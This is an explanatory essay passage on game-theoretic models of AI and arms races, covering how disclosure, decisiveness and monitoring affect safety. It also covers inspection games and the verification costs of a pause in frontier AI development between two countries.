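Pr(i wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

The number m measures the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 60 percent of the time at m = 4, 67 percent at m = 7, and almost always at m = 100. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes that of Armstrong and his co-authors.

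State i's expected payoff is

sᵢ Pr(i wins) + (1 − e)sⱼ Pr(j wins).

The equilibria use a function F(c), the probability that a state's capability plus a random term for luck comes to less than c. When neither state knows any capability, both choose

s = μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)]).

A less decisive race spreads F out, which shrinks the bracket and raises safety. When each state knows its own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the safety level it chooses as the integral of F(c)ᵉ from minus infinity to x, divided by F(x)ᵉ. Both safety levels have a maximum of 1.

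When capabilities are public, most levels of enmity have no simple formula, but the conditions are manageable at e = 1. If the leader's odds of winning are r, its capability lead Δ satisfies mΔ = ln r + r − 1/r. The leader chooses a safety level of (1 + r)/m and the laggard chooses (1 + 1/r)/m, as long as neither exceeds 1. These conditions give the following risks of disaster.

| Known lead in capability | m = 4 | m = 7 | Highest score always wins |
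|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 71% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 34% | 20% |

Luck makes close races much safer, since a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory, but it makes lopsided races slightly more dangerous, because a trailing team that neglects safety sometimes wins.

### Is openness safer than secrecy?

Emery-Xu and his co-authors report that public capabilities are less dangerous than private ones unless the race is highly decisive. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, they put the crossover at m = 6. An earlier draft by the same three, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives average safety levels for m = 4 and m = 7, which correspond to the private and public risks below. The other figures come from the models' formulas.

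| State of knowledge | m = 4 | m = 7 | Highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| Each knows its own | 36% | 45% | 49% |
| Both know both | 31% | 47% | 49% |

They argue that states that know they are closely matched respond quickly when corner-cutting becomes less rewarding. States that know only their own strength respond more slowly, because a weak state still hopes that a gamble will succeed. They conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when progress is hard to predict, and that secrecy is safer near the end. Applying this to AI in the draft, they argue that if developers can reach transformative AI by adding computing power to known methods, the race is decisive and developers should obscure their performance. If developers must instead search widely among untested ideas, disclosure is better.

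The crossover at m = 6 depends on the chosen values of μ and e. At these values, private and public information are equally risky even when the highest score always wins (last column), so a small change can change which is riskier. With the same enmity and μ = 4, Armstrong et al.'s formulas give a risk of 8 percent with private information and 21 percent with public information, so luck would have to close a much larger gap.

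The private-information figures have a more serious problem, because the formula behind them gives the wrong result when μ is close to zero. Both states are then equally capable and have nothing to learn, so they should choose the same safety level with no information, private information or public information. At full enmity with m = 4, the conditions for no information and public information both give a safety level of 0.5, but the private-information formula gives 0.35. The derivation in the draft lets a rival's choice of safety depend on its luck, which no state knows when it chooses.

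Solving for the equilibrium directly from the payoff formula, with m = 4, μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, gives a risk of about 25 percent under private information, compared with 31 percent under public information. Secrecy is therefore still safer at these values in a moderately decisive race, so it is doubtful that luck reverses the information hazard when enmity is high. The point about the cliff still holds, because the risks in close races under public information do not depend on the faulty formula.

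In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution readers against relying too heavily on any one model, "including our own", and urge them to check its assumptions against real races. They also see some evidence from AI as contradicting the earlier model, since leading laboratories published their results on capabilities and still invested in safety. But that model also predicts full safety when the leader is far enough ahead or enmity is low, so the observation is only weak evidence against it.

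### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. But a losing state may also run dangerous tests, so Emery-Xu and his co-authors define overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ.

If neither state knows any capability, this multiplies the earlier safety level, before the cap at 1, by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). With e = 0.9 and equal weights, the multiplier is 0.55, and at m = 7 the risk rises from 7 to 49 percent. Caution still slows each state as much as before, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival. In the paper's simulations and formulas, the risk rises under all three information conditions as the loser's share grows from nothing to a half.

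### Four historical races

The 2023 paper illustrates the two effects of information with four cases, which it sorts by how much risk the lagging state took.

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The race for long-range missiles: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | The space race: high risk | The Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

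In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that an honest display of capabilities might have prevented the race. Yet the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew that it was ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals slow down once they learn that one of them is far ahead.

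The space race is their example of public knowledge spurring close competitors. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and it launched its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without public tests, and because it kept them secret, rivals had no known leader to catch up with.

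States that could build nuclear weapons but joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty are weak evidence that a visible, hopeless gap discourages racing, because they also received civilian technology in return and faced retaliation if they broke the rules. The model includes neither factor. The classification of South Africa is also debatable, since the superpowers were decades ahead of it. The cases illustrate how the mechanisms might work in practice, but they provide little evidence on which effect is stronger.

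The atomic bomb is a better illustration of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was within reach. The United States then spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, despite Edward Teller's fear that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It did so partly because it feared a German bomb. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

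### When a laboratory chooses what to reveal

These models treat knowledge of capabilities as given, but a real developer can decide how much to disclose and may have good reasons to disclose something. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, since advanced projects find such dangers more often. A rival that draws this inference may speed up its own research.

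Suppose 60 percent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 40 percent. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 2 and a less advanced one's by 1. Preparing a warning lowers a laboratory's payoff by between 0 and 5, with every amount equally likely, and issuing it raises the payoff by 1.4. In equilibrium, 8 percent of advanced laboratories and 18 percent of the others issue a warning, because the advanced ones lose more if the rival speeds up. A laboratory that issues a warning therefore has a 40 percent chance of being advanced. At that chance, the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after half of all warnings.

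A subsidy that raises the benefit to 2.1 increases the reporting rates to 12 and 27 percent, but the rival now speeds up after 75 percent of warnings. The chance that a sender is advanced stays at 40 percent. Someone who checked only the number and technical content of the reports would not see that the race had sped up.

Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident, even after allowing for the rival's response, if the laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too. If a warning would not reduce that risk, the laboratory would stay silent. With outside rewards, this result is no longer guaranteed, because a warning can be profitable even when it raises the risk. A confidential channel can reduce the rival's response to each public warning.

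Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### No room for a conditional promise

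*Racing to the Precipice* and the 2023 paper by Emery-Xu and his co-authors both use static models, so no team or state in them can offer to keep its precautions as long as its rivals keep theirs. Information can therefore only help a team judge how much safety to give up. Armstrong and his co-authors mention agreements as a way out of the equilibrium and note that secrecy could make them harder to reach, but their equations include neither agreements nor this effect of secrecy. Emery-Xu and his co-authors leave the question to future work, observing that information may raise welfare when states can condition their behaviour on each other's.

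AI developers already make promises of this kind. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes commitments that apply only when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. To apply these commitments, Anthropic needs to know what precautions its rivals are taking, which it could not learn from their scores on a capability test.

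Even information about capabilities can have a different effect once developers can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Fudenberg and Koh's dynamic race, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace.

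## Why does seeing a rival's weapon stocks lower arms in a race that runs over time?

A state that sees its rival's weapons can respond to them, and a state that expects a response gains less from each weapon it buys. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987), in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation*, calculated the size of this effect by comparing two equilibria of a race that runs over time. In the open-loop equilibrium, countries cannot see each other's stocks and commit to their purchases in advance. In the feedback equilibrium, they adjust their purchases to the stocks they see. The published version, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1990), reports fewer arms and higher welfare in the feedback equilibrium.

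Both open-loop and feedback approaches already existed. In 1972, Dagobert Brito used open-loop strategies to turn Richardson's equations into a game between countries with their own aims. Simaan and Cruz found a feedback solution in *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint* (1975).

### Guns against butter

The model has two countries, the West and the East. The West is a market economy that pays for weapons out of taxes, and the East is a planned economy. In both, more weapons mean less consumption and leisure for people, and the two governments face the same trade-off.

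Let x be the West's stock of weapons, y the East's, and u the West's purchases per year. The West's payoff in any year is

−½θ₂u² + θ₃(x − y) − ½θ₄(x − y)²

and the East's is the same with the roles reversed. The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ₂ is the burden of buying weapons. Each unit costs more than the one before, and the last one costs θ₂u.
- θ₃ is the security that a country gains from a small lead.
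- θ₄ is the rate at which additional lead loses its value.
- r is the discount rate, and d is the share of the stock that wears out each year.

The full model also has a coefficient θ₁ on u itself. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw note that setting θ₁ to zero avoids negative stocks under cooperation, and the calculations below do the same.

Security depends only on the difference between the stocks, so if both countries add ten units, neither is any safer. Each would ideally have a lead of θ₃/θ₄, but they cannot both be ahead. An authority that cared equally about both would therefore buy no new weapons and let the existing ones wear out. But this moratorium is not an equilibrium, because each country would break it if nothing stopped it: the first new unit costs almost nothing and gives its buyer a lead.

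### When neither can see the other

Suppose the two stocks are equal and the West considers buying one more unit. The East has committed to its purchases and will not react. The extra unit adds θ₃ a year to the West's security at first, and this gain shrinks at rate d as the unit wears out. Discounted at rate r, it is worth θ₃/(r + d) in total. The West buys until the last unit costs as much as it is worth, which gives

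u = θ₃/[(r + d)θ₂].

Stocks settle at u/d, where yearly purchases u replace the weapons that wear out at rate d. With r = d = 0.05 and θ₂ = θ₃ = 1, each country buys 10 units a year and ends up with 200.

Planning further ahead makes this equilibrium worse. Countries that discounted the future at 20 percent a year instead of 5 would buy only 4 units. Bar-El, Kagan and Tishler (2009), in *Short-term versus long-term military planning*, found a similar effect in a model they applied to Israel and Syria. Israel's discounted utility over 25 years was 37.5 if both countries planned one five-year period at a time and 31.1 if both planned for the whole 25 years. Syria's was 10.3 in the first case and 7.9 in the second. Yet each country did better by planning for the whole period, whatever the other did.

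### When both can see

If the East can see the West's stock, it will buy more when it falls behind. Suppose it buys γ extra units a year for each unit of the West's lead. If the West buys one more unit and otherwise keeps to its plan, the lead it gains from that unit shrinks at rate d + γ instead of d. The extra unit is therefore worth only θ₃/(r + d + γ), and the West buys less.

The size of γ has to follow from the East's own interests. Let L be a country's lead, which is negative if it is behind, and suppose that the value of being in that position is

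V(L) = V₀ + pL − ½PL².

One more unit of lead is then worth p − PL, so the country buys (p − PL)/θ₂ a year. Its rival, whose lead is −L, buys (p + PL)/θ₂. A lead therefore shrinks at rate d + 2P/θ₂, partly because the laggard buys more and partly because the leader buys less. For these purchases to be optimal at every point, the value of the position must satisfy

rV(L) = −(p − PL)²/(2θ₂) + θ₃L − ½θ₄L² − (p − PL)(d + 2P/θ₂)L.

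The first three terms on the right are this year's payoff, and the last is the change in value as the lead shrinks. Since the equation must hold for every L, the terms in L² and the terms in L must balance separately:

3P²/θ₂ + (r + 2d)P = θ₄
p(r + d + P/θ₂) = θ₃

The first equation gives

P = (θ₂/6)[√((r + 2d)² + 12θ₄/θ₂) − (r + 2d)].

(It also has a negative solution, but then any lead would grow without limit.) From the second equation, a country with no lead buys

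u = θ₃/[(r + d)θ₂ + P].

This differs from the open-loop formula only by the P in the denominator, and γ is P/θ₂.

With θ₄ = 0.01 and the other values as before, P is about 0.038, so a rival that falls behind makes up about 3.8 percent of the gap each year through extra purchases. This response lowers each country's purchases by more than a quarter.

| | Purchases per year | Stock in the long run | Payoff per year |
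|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other | 10 | 200 | −50 |
| Both see | 7.25 | 145 | −26.3 |
| Cooperation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are per country and leave out constants. If the countries start with equal stocks, these payoffs apply in every year from the first, because purchases stay constant while the stocks build up. Purchases fall by 27 percent but the loss falls by 47 percent, because the burden rises with the square of purchases. Seeing each other's stocks therefore gives the countries almost half of the gain they would get from full cooperation.

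The two countries need no treaty to keep arms lower. Each country bases its purchases only on the two current stocks, so it doesn't need to remember how they arose and doesn't threaten to punish past conduct. When the West buys more weapons, the East becomes less secure, so another weapon is worth more to it and it buys more too. Since each country would want to respond this way from any pair of stocks, the equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

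### Seeing and being seen

Monitoring lowers arms in this model because each country knows that the other would notice and respond to any extra purchase. It doesn't prevent surprises or mistaken estimates, since nothing in the model is random and each country predicts the other's stock correctly in both equilibria. Even without monitoring, the West knows that the East will end up with 200 units.

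Secret monitoring would not reduce arms purchases here. If the West had a spy satellite that the East did not know about, the East would go on buying 10 units a year, and the West's best reply would still be 10.

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw do not consider the case where only one side can see the other's weapon stocks and both sides know this. Solving their equations for this case, with the same numbers and equal starting stocks, gives these average yearly payoffs.

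| Who can see | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −50 | −50 |
| Only the West | −27.0 | −40.2 |
| Both | −26.3 | −26.3 |

When only the West can see its rival's stock, the East holds back because the West will respond to its purchases. The West gains a lead of about 15 units and then buys less too, since each further unit of lead is worth less to it. Even the East is better off than when neither can see. The West would gain slightly more by revealing its own stock to the East. Both countries therefore have reason to show their weapons as well as to look at the other's. Real states often hide their weapons, and one likely reason is that a rival could use the information to plan an attack, which the model leaves out.

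### What arms data can reveal

In the feedback equilibrium, stocks follow Richardson's equations. In the example, the coefficient on the rival's stock is 0.038, the coefficient on a country's own stock is 0.088 and the constant is 7.25. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control* describes the same link between the equilibrium and Richardson's equations for a race in discrete stages, and suggests using it to predict the coefficients from countries' costs.

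The open-loop equilibrium produces equations of the same form as Richardson's. If one country starts with fewer weapons, it plans from the outset to buy more, and its purchases look like a reaction to the rival's stock. The apparent coefficients are 0.043, 0.093 and 10. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw consider it inappropriate to interpret these coefficients as reactions, since the countries cannot respond to anything they observe. A good fit between Richardson's equations and data on arms would therefore not show that the countries could see each other's weapon stocks.

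### How far the result extends

The benefit of monitoring depends on θ₄. The table keeps the other values fixed, so that purchases without monitoring are always 10.

| θ₄ | Desired lead | Purchases when both see | Payoff per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 10 | −50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.4 | −44.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.25 | −26.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.9 | −7.4 |

Security is linear in the lead when θ₄ = 0. A country that is 50 units behind gains as much from another weapon as one that is level with its rival, so it has no reason to buy more when it falls behind. Its rival expects no response and buys as many weapons as it would without monitoring. Monitoring also makes no difference when θ₃ = 0, because neither country wants a lead and both stop buying weapons anyway.

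Impatience also weakens the effect. With a discount rate of 20 percent and θ₄ = 0.01, monitoring lowers purchases only from 4 to 3.6, because the rival's response comes too late to matter much.

Observation can also increase harmful accumulation. In *International aspects of pollution control* (1992), the same two economists found that countries sharing a polluted environment pollute more when they cannot commit in advance. De Zeeuw (2024), in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, gives formulas for the equilibria with and without commitment. Suppose that two countries each get 10e − ½e² from emitting e units a year and lose 0.005s² from a shared stock s, of which 5 percent disappears each year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the stock settles at 44 if they cooperate, 80 if they commit to emission paths, and 103 if each adjusts to the stock it observes.

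The reaction coefficient is again 0.038, but with the opposite sign. A country that sees more pollution emits less, so each country can emit an extra unit knowing that the other will partly make up for it. The other country's reaction therefore removes part of the harm that the polluter would otherwise suffer, whereas in the arms race it takes away part of the buyer's gain.

Whether monitoring lowers arms therefore depends on how a country responds when it sees its rival pull ahead. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw assume that θ₄ is positive, so that a country that is behind always tries harder. In other arms races it might give up instead, which would give its rival an extra reason to build a lead. Their formula can represent a mild case of this if θ₄ is slightly negative, which means that each unit of lead is worth more than the last. At θ₄ = −0.001, purchases when both countries can see each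 other's stocks are 10.9, higher than without monitoring.

There may also be more than one outcome when countries can observe each other. The pollution figure of 103 comes from the equilibrium in which emissions fall in a straight line as the stock rises. *International Pollution Control* (Dockner and Long, 1991) showed that more complicated rules can bring countries close to the cooperative stock if the discount rate is low enough. These rules also depend only on the current stock and involve no threats, but they work only from certain starting levels of pollution.

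Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw likewise consider only straight-line rules, so their derivation does not rule out other equilibria with more or fewer arms. In *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*, Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010) found only one equilibrium of this kind in a related model of conflict when the rules had to cover every possible state of the contest, but this result may not hold for the arms race.

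### When the weapons can be used

In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, a state that falls behind is less secure, but it always survives and can catch up. In Fearon's model, a state with a large enough lead can attack and eliminate its rival. As in the first model, states see and respond to each other's weapons, and their choices depend only on current stocks, but a response may come too late to prevent an attack.

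Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms as the defender. Each state has an income of 1 per period, a unit of arms costs 0.5, conquest raises income by 80 percent, and the discount factor is 0.9. Fearon's formulas then give very different results for two leads of similar size.

| Arms | Chance that the leader builds | Chance that the laggard builds | Chance of an attack that period |
|---|---|---|---|
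| 5 to 4 | 0.6% | 93% | 0.04% |
| 5 to 3 | 94% | 7% | 99.6% |

At 5 to 4, the leader needs one more unit to attack, and the laggard almost always builds in time to prevent it. At 5 to 3, the leader can already win. The laggard could restore a safe balance only by building while the leader did not, so it usually saves its money and the leader attacks. The states choose at random because each one's best move depends on what the other is doing at that moment. Fearon suggests reading the percentages as uncertainty about particular leaders' preferences.

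Better monitoring lowers arms in this model too, but here the reason is that earlier detection lets each state manage with a smaller reserve against surprise. If a rival can secretly add b units before anyone responds, a state needs more than b/(m − 1) units to be safe, where m is the force ratio required for a successful attack. With m = 1.5, it needs more than two units if the rival can add one in secret, and more than eight if the rival can add four.

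A smaller reserve may also prevent a war at the start. In a version of the model where each state wins a war with some probability, the states in one example safely stop at three units each. If a lead in arms raises the chance of victory more steeply, they are not safe until they reach six, and if they start with three or fewer, they would rather fight at even odds than pay for the race. Better monitoring can reduce this motive for war by lowering the number of units they need to be safe.

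Yet monitoring can also make peaceful states more likely to arm. Fearon considers states that do not know whether their rival is greedy, meaning that it values conquest, or merely wants security. Both start with one unit, and two units each would be enough to deter even greedy states. Greedy states always build the second unit. A peaceful state builds it if the chance that its rival is greedy exceeds

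c(1 − δ)/(δvq),

where c is the cost of a unit, v is income, δ is the discount factor and q is the chance that an attacker with two units defeats a defender with one. Faster monitoring shortens each period and so raises δ, which lowers this threshold. With c = 0.5, v = 1 and q = 2/3, it falls from 19 to 13 percent as δ rises from 0.8 to 0.85. A short period makes building cheap relative to the future that it protects, so a peaceful state insures itself against a smaller risk.

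The extra arms may be worth having because they can prevent war. Suppose 15 percent of states are greedy. At δ = 0.8, peaceful states do not build, and in about a quarter of pairs a greedy state meets a peaceful one and attacks it. At δ = 0.85, every state builds the second unit and no war occurs.

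## Can restraint be made conditional on compliance without monitoring?

If neither side in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ever learns anything about the other's conduct, neither can respond to it, so both race in every period, however patient they are.

B's plan can depend on the date, B's own past choices and perhaps a coin toss, but not on A's past choices, because B never observes them. A's choice today therefore can't affect B's later choices. It affects only today's payoff, which is higher if A races, whatever B does. So A races in every period, and by the same reasoning so does B. A treaty that threatened to punish violations would change nothing, because neither side would know when a violation had occurred.

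Exchanging reports would not help. They would be cheap talk, and each side would report that it had complied.

One-sided monitoring would not help either. Suppose A can see what B does, but B cannot see what A does. B cannot react to A, so A races in every period. B knows that A will race whatever B does, so B races too. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, by contrast, one-sided monitoring helped both countries because the West would respond to the East's purchases. In the prisoner's dilemma, A cannot respond to B by withdrawing restraint because A is already racing.

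The argument does not apply to every game. Two states in a stag hunt can hold back without monitoring if they trust each other, and some technologies may be so dangerous that a state would hold back even if its rival did not. But in those cases neither state's restraint depends on the other's compliance.

### Substitutes for inspectors

The proof rules out conditional restraint without information, but spies and satellites can supply that information without inspectors or the rival's consent. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (2023), Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens's revised and retitled version of their paper on the folk theorem, assumes that states observe each other's arms perfectly. They concede that real states do not, but argue that intelligence services give a reasonably good idea of a rival's military power.

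A state's own losses can also reveal a violation. In the payoff table, A gets 2 if both sides hold back and 0 if B races. If A can see its payoff at the end of each period, it knows exactly what B did, and it has perfect monitoring without a single inspector. (The proof above therefore needs the payoffs to stay hidden too.)

Arms races seldom provide such prompt feedback. A secret weapon may do no harm until the rival uses it or threatens to, perhaps years after building it. A state that discovers a violation only when it is defeated can no longer punish the rival. Losses can replace monitoring only if they come early and leave the victim able to respond.

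A 1989 American government assessment of verification for the START nuclear treaty made a similar point. It distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

### How much detection is enough

Detection need not be certain. Suppose that in each period a violation is detected with probability q, that both sides learn of any detection, and that there are no false alarms. Both sides follow a grim-trigger strategy, which only a detected violation sets off.

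A side that cheats once gets T today. With probability q it then faces a race worth R in every later period, and with probability 1 − q the agreement continues as if nothing had happened. Restraint holds if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qR + (1 − q)C]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in q gives

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C)/[δ(C − R)].

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the right side reduces to (1 − δ)/δ.

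| Discount factor δ | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

Below δ = 0.5, even certain detection would not be enough. At δ = 0.9, a violation gains 1 today, while detection lowers the violator's payoff by 1 in every later period, a loss worth 9 today. A one-in-nine chance of detection therefore offsets the gain. The required probability of detection rises with the gain from violating. If advancing alone were worth 4 instead of 3, every figure in the table would double, and at δ = 0.5 no monitoring could sustain the agreement.

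The same threshold deters a side that plans to keep cheating. At q = 1/9, it could expect to advance alone for nine periods before detection. With δ = 0.9, that plan is worth 20, the same as permanent restraint. The other side would receive S, which is zero, in each of those periods.

These low figures depend on the inspectors having another chance every period. Now suppose that a single undetected violation wins a permanent lead, worth 3 in every period, while a detected one leads to racing worth 1. With P as the chance of detection in time, restraint requires 2 ≥ 3(1 − P) + P, so P must be at least 50 percent, however patient the state is. In general,

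P ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

This fraction is the minimum probability with which the violator must end up in a race instead of in the lead. It equals the lowest discount factor for grim trigger under perfect monitoring, which is the minimum weight a state had to give to the future.

### Random inspections

An inspectorate can achieve such detection probabilities without inspecting every site. If it visits one of nine sites at random each period and always detects any violation there, then q is 1/9, which is just enough at δ = 0.9.

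Melvin Dresher studied a harder problem, in which an inspector has only a few visits to spread over many periods. The other side can violate the rules once, and it can count the visits. A visit in the same period always catches the violation, and otherwise the violation succeeds. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016) solves this game and several extensions.

Suppose an inspector can make one visit over two periods, and a violator gains 1 if a violation succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The other side would cheat in the first period if the inspector always saved the visit for the second, and in the second if the inspector always visited in the first. In the solution, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/3. Cheating at once then succeeds two times in three, for an expected gain of 1/3. Waiting also yields 1/3, because one time in three the visit has been used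 and the other side can cheat safely in the second period.

With twelve periods and the same payoffs, von Stengel's formula gives an 8 percent chance of a visit in the first period if the inspector has one visit, 15 percent with two and 22 percent with three. An agreement that needed an 11 percent chance of detection could therefore start with a budget of two visits. But it would stop deterring violations once the inspector had made both, because the other side would know that none remained. Deciding independently at random each period whether to visit avoids this problem. At 11 percent per period, this requires only 1.3 visits on average over twelve periods, although the inspectorate must be able to pay for more if more are drawn.

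In these games, the inspector's optimal probability of visiting depends on the number of periods and visits left and on the penalty for a failed violation, but not on how many violations have already succeeded. The inspector can therefore follow the optimal strategy without knowing whether anyone has cheated. This matters for violations carried out in steps, such as diverting small amounts of nuclear material until there is enough for a bomb.

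Announcing the odds of an inspection can also help, provided the dates stay secret. When the two sides choose simultaneously, the inspected side cheats with some probability. If the inspector can instead commit publicly to the same inspection probabilities, the inspected side complies for as long as visits remain, a result that goes back to the mathematician Michael Maschler.

In Dresher's game, the inspector catches a violation only if a visit coincides with it. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty studied inspections in which what matters is how soon the inspector detects a violation. A secret weapons or AI programme usually raises this second problem, because it lasts for months and an inspector who finds it halfway through may still be in time to act.

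### What it costs to deter a secret AI programme

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it, agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities while they continue safety research, but either might advance in secret. Gan examines how much monitoring would deter this and whether both countries would pay for it.

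The payoffs are T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, which is the order of a prisoner's dilemma. They are calculated from assumed stakes. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control over the other at 4, and it expects half of that control unless only one side advances. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both values is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint, for instance, is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

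The leader proposes a level of monitoring m, the average number of findings per month that a secret programme would generate. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m in advance, and each then decides privately whether to comply. If one breaks out and a finding comes within a limited time w, the other can restart its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If no finding comes in that time, the violator gets 3.2 and the victim 0.6.

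An undetected breakout is final in this game, so the 50 percent calculation above carries over with different payoffs. The required chance of timely detection is

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent.

At that chance, a breakout is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5, the same as compliance.

Findings arrive at random at a rate of m per month, so the chance that none comes within w months is e^(−mw). For this chance to be no more than 68 percent, mw must be at least 0.383. At the start of the pause, w is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum rate, a secret programme would run for 31 months on average before a finding, much longer than the 12 months it needs.

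This lower limit is the deterrence bound. There is also an upper limit, the participation bound, because each country can refuse an agreement. An agreement raises a country's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, so neither will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than 1.5, which caps m at 1.5/27, or 0.056 per month. An agreement is possible when the deterrence bound is below the participation bound, as it is at the start. Monitoring then reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

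Monitoring at this level deters a breakout by making it no better than compliance, but it offers little protection against a government that tries one anyway, because the attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut the success rate to 10 percent, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Even if both countries spent that entire gain on monitoring, an early breakout would succeed about half the time.

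An agreement can also fail if a country misjudges its rival. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 4 to the follower instead of 3.2. Deterring a breakout would then require a 50 percent chance of detection, at a cost of 1.56 to each country, so no agreement would be possible. If the leader wrongly believed the value was 3.2, it would propose the cheaper monitoring, and the follower would accept and then break out.

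### Less time to respond

The countries' capabilities stay fixed during the pause, but in Gan's example their computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity grows as the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A secret programme launched a year into the pause therefore starts with twice the research capacity of one launched on the first day, with the same amount of progress to make.

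The time to respond does not halve, because the follower also progresses by picking up the leader's ideas. This diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so a follower only six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Growing computing power speeds up the follower's own research but not diffusion.

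| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required chance of timely detection stays at 32 percent throughout, but achieving it costs more as the inspectors have less time. In month 18.9, the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, and the necessary monitoring begins to cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement. By month 24, both countries would prefer a race, worth 1.0, to an agreement worth 0.70, even though the leader's advantage is unchanged and monitoring could still deter a breakout.

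A fixed standard for inspectors would fail for the same reason. Requiring them to find any violation within a year would be adequate at the start of the pause, but a programme launched in month 12 would catch up in less than nine months.

### How far to trust the dates

The table below shows how the last month in which an agreement is possible changes when Gan alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Last possible month |
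|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and borrows no ideas | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

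The example assumes a 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a secret programme could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the game no longer applies and the figure does not mark a breakdown. The result for a follower with equal computing power is more worrying, because it would need only 4.4 months to draw level. At half the monitoring cost, though, the two could at least begin an agreement.

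All the inputs are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the follower's lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that monitoring has the same cost however little of the pause remains, and that inspectors never report a violation that did not happen. The specific dates are less reliable than the general conclusion that, if computing power keeps growing during a pause, the same visible lead gives less time to respond.

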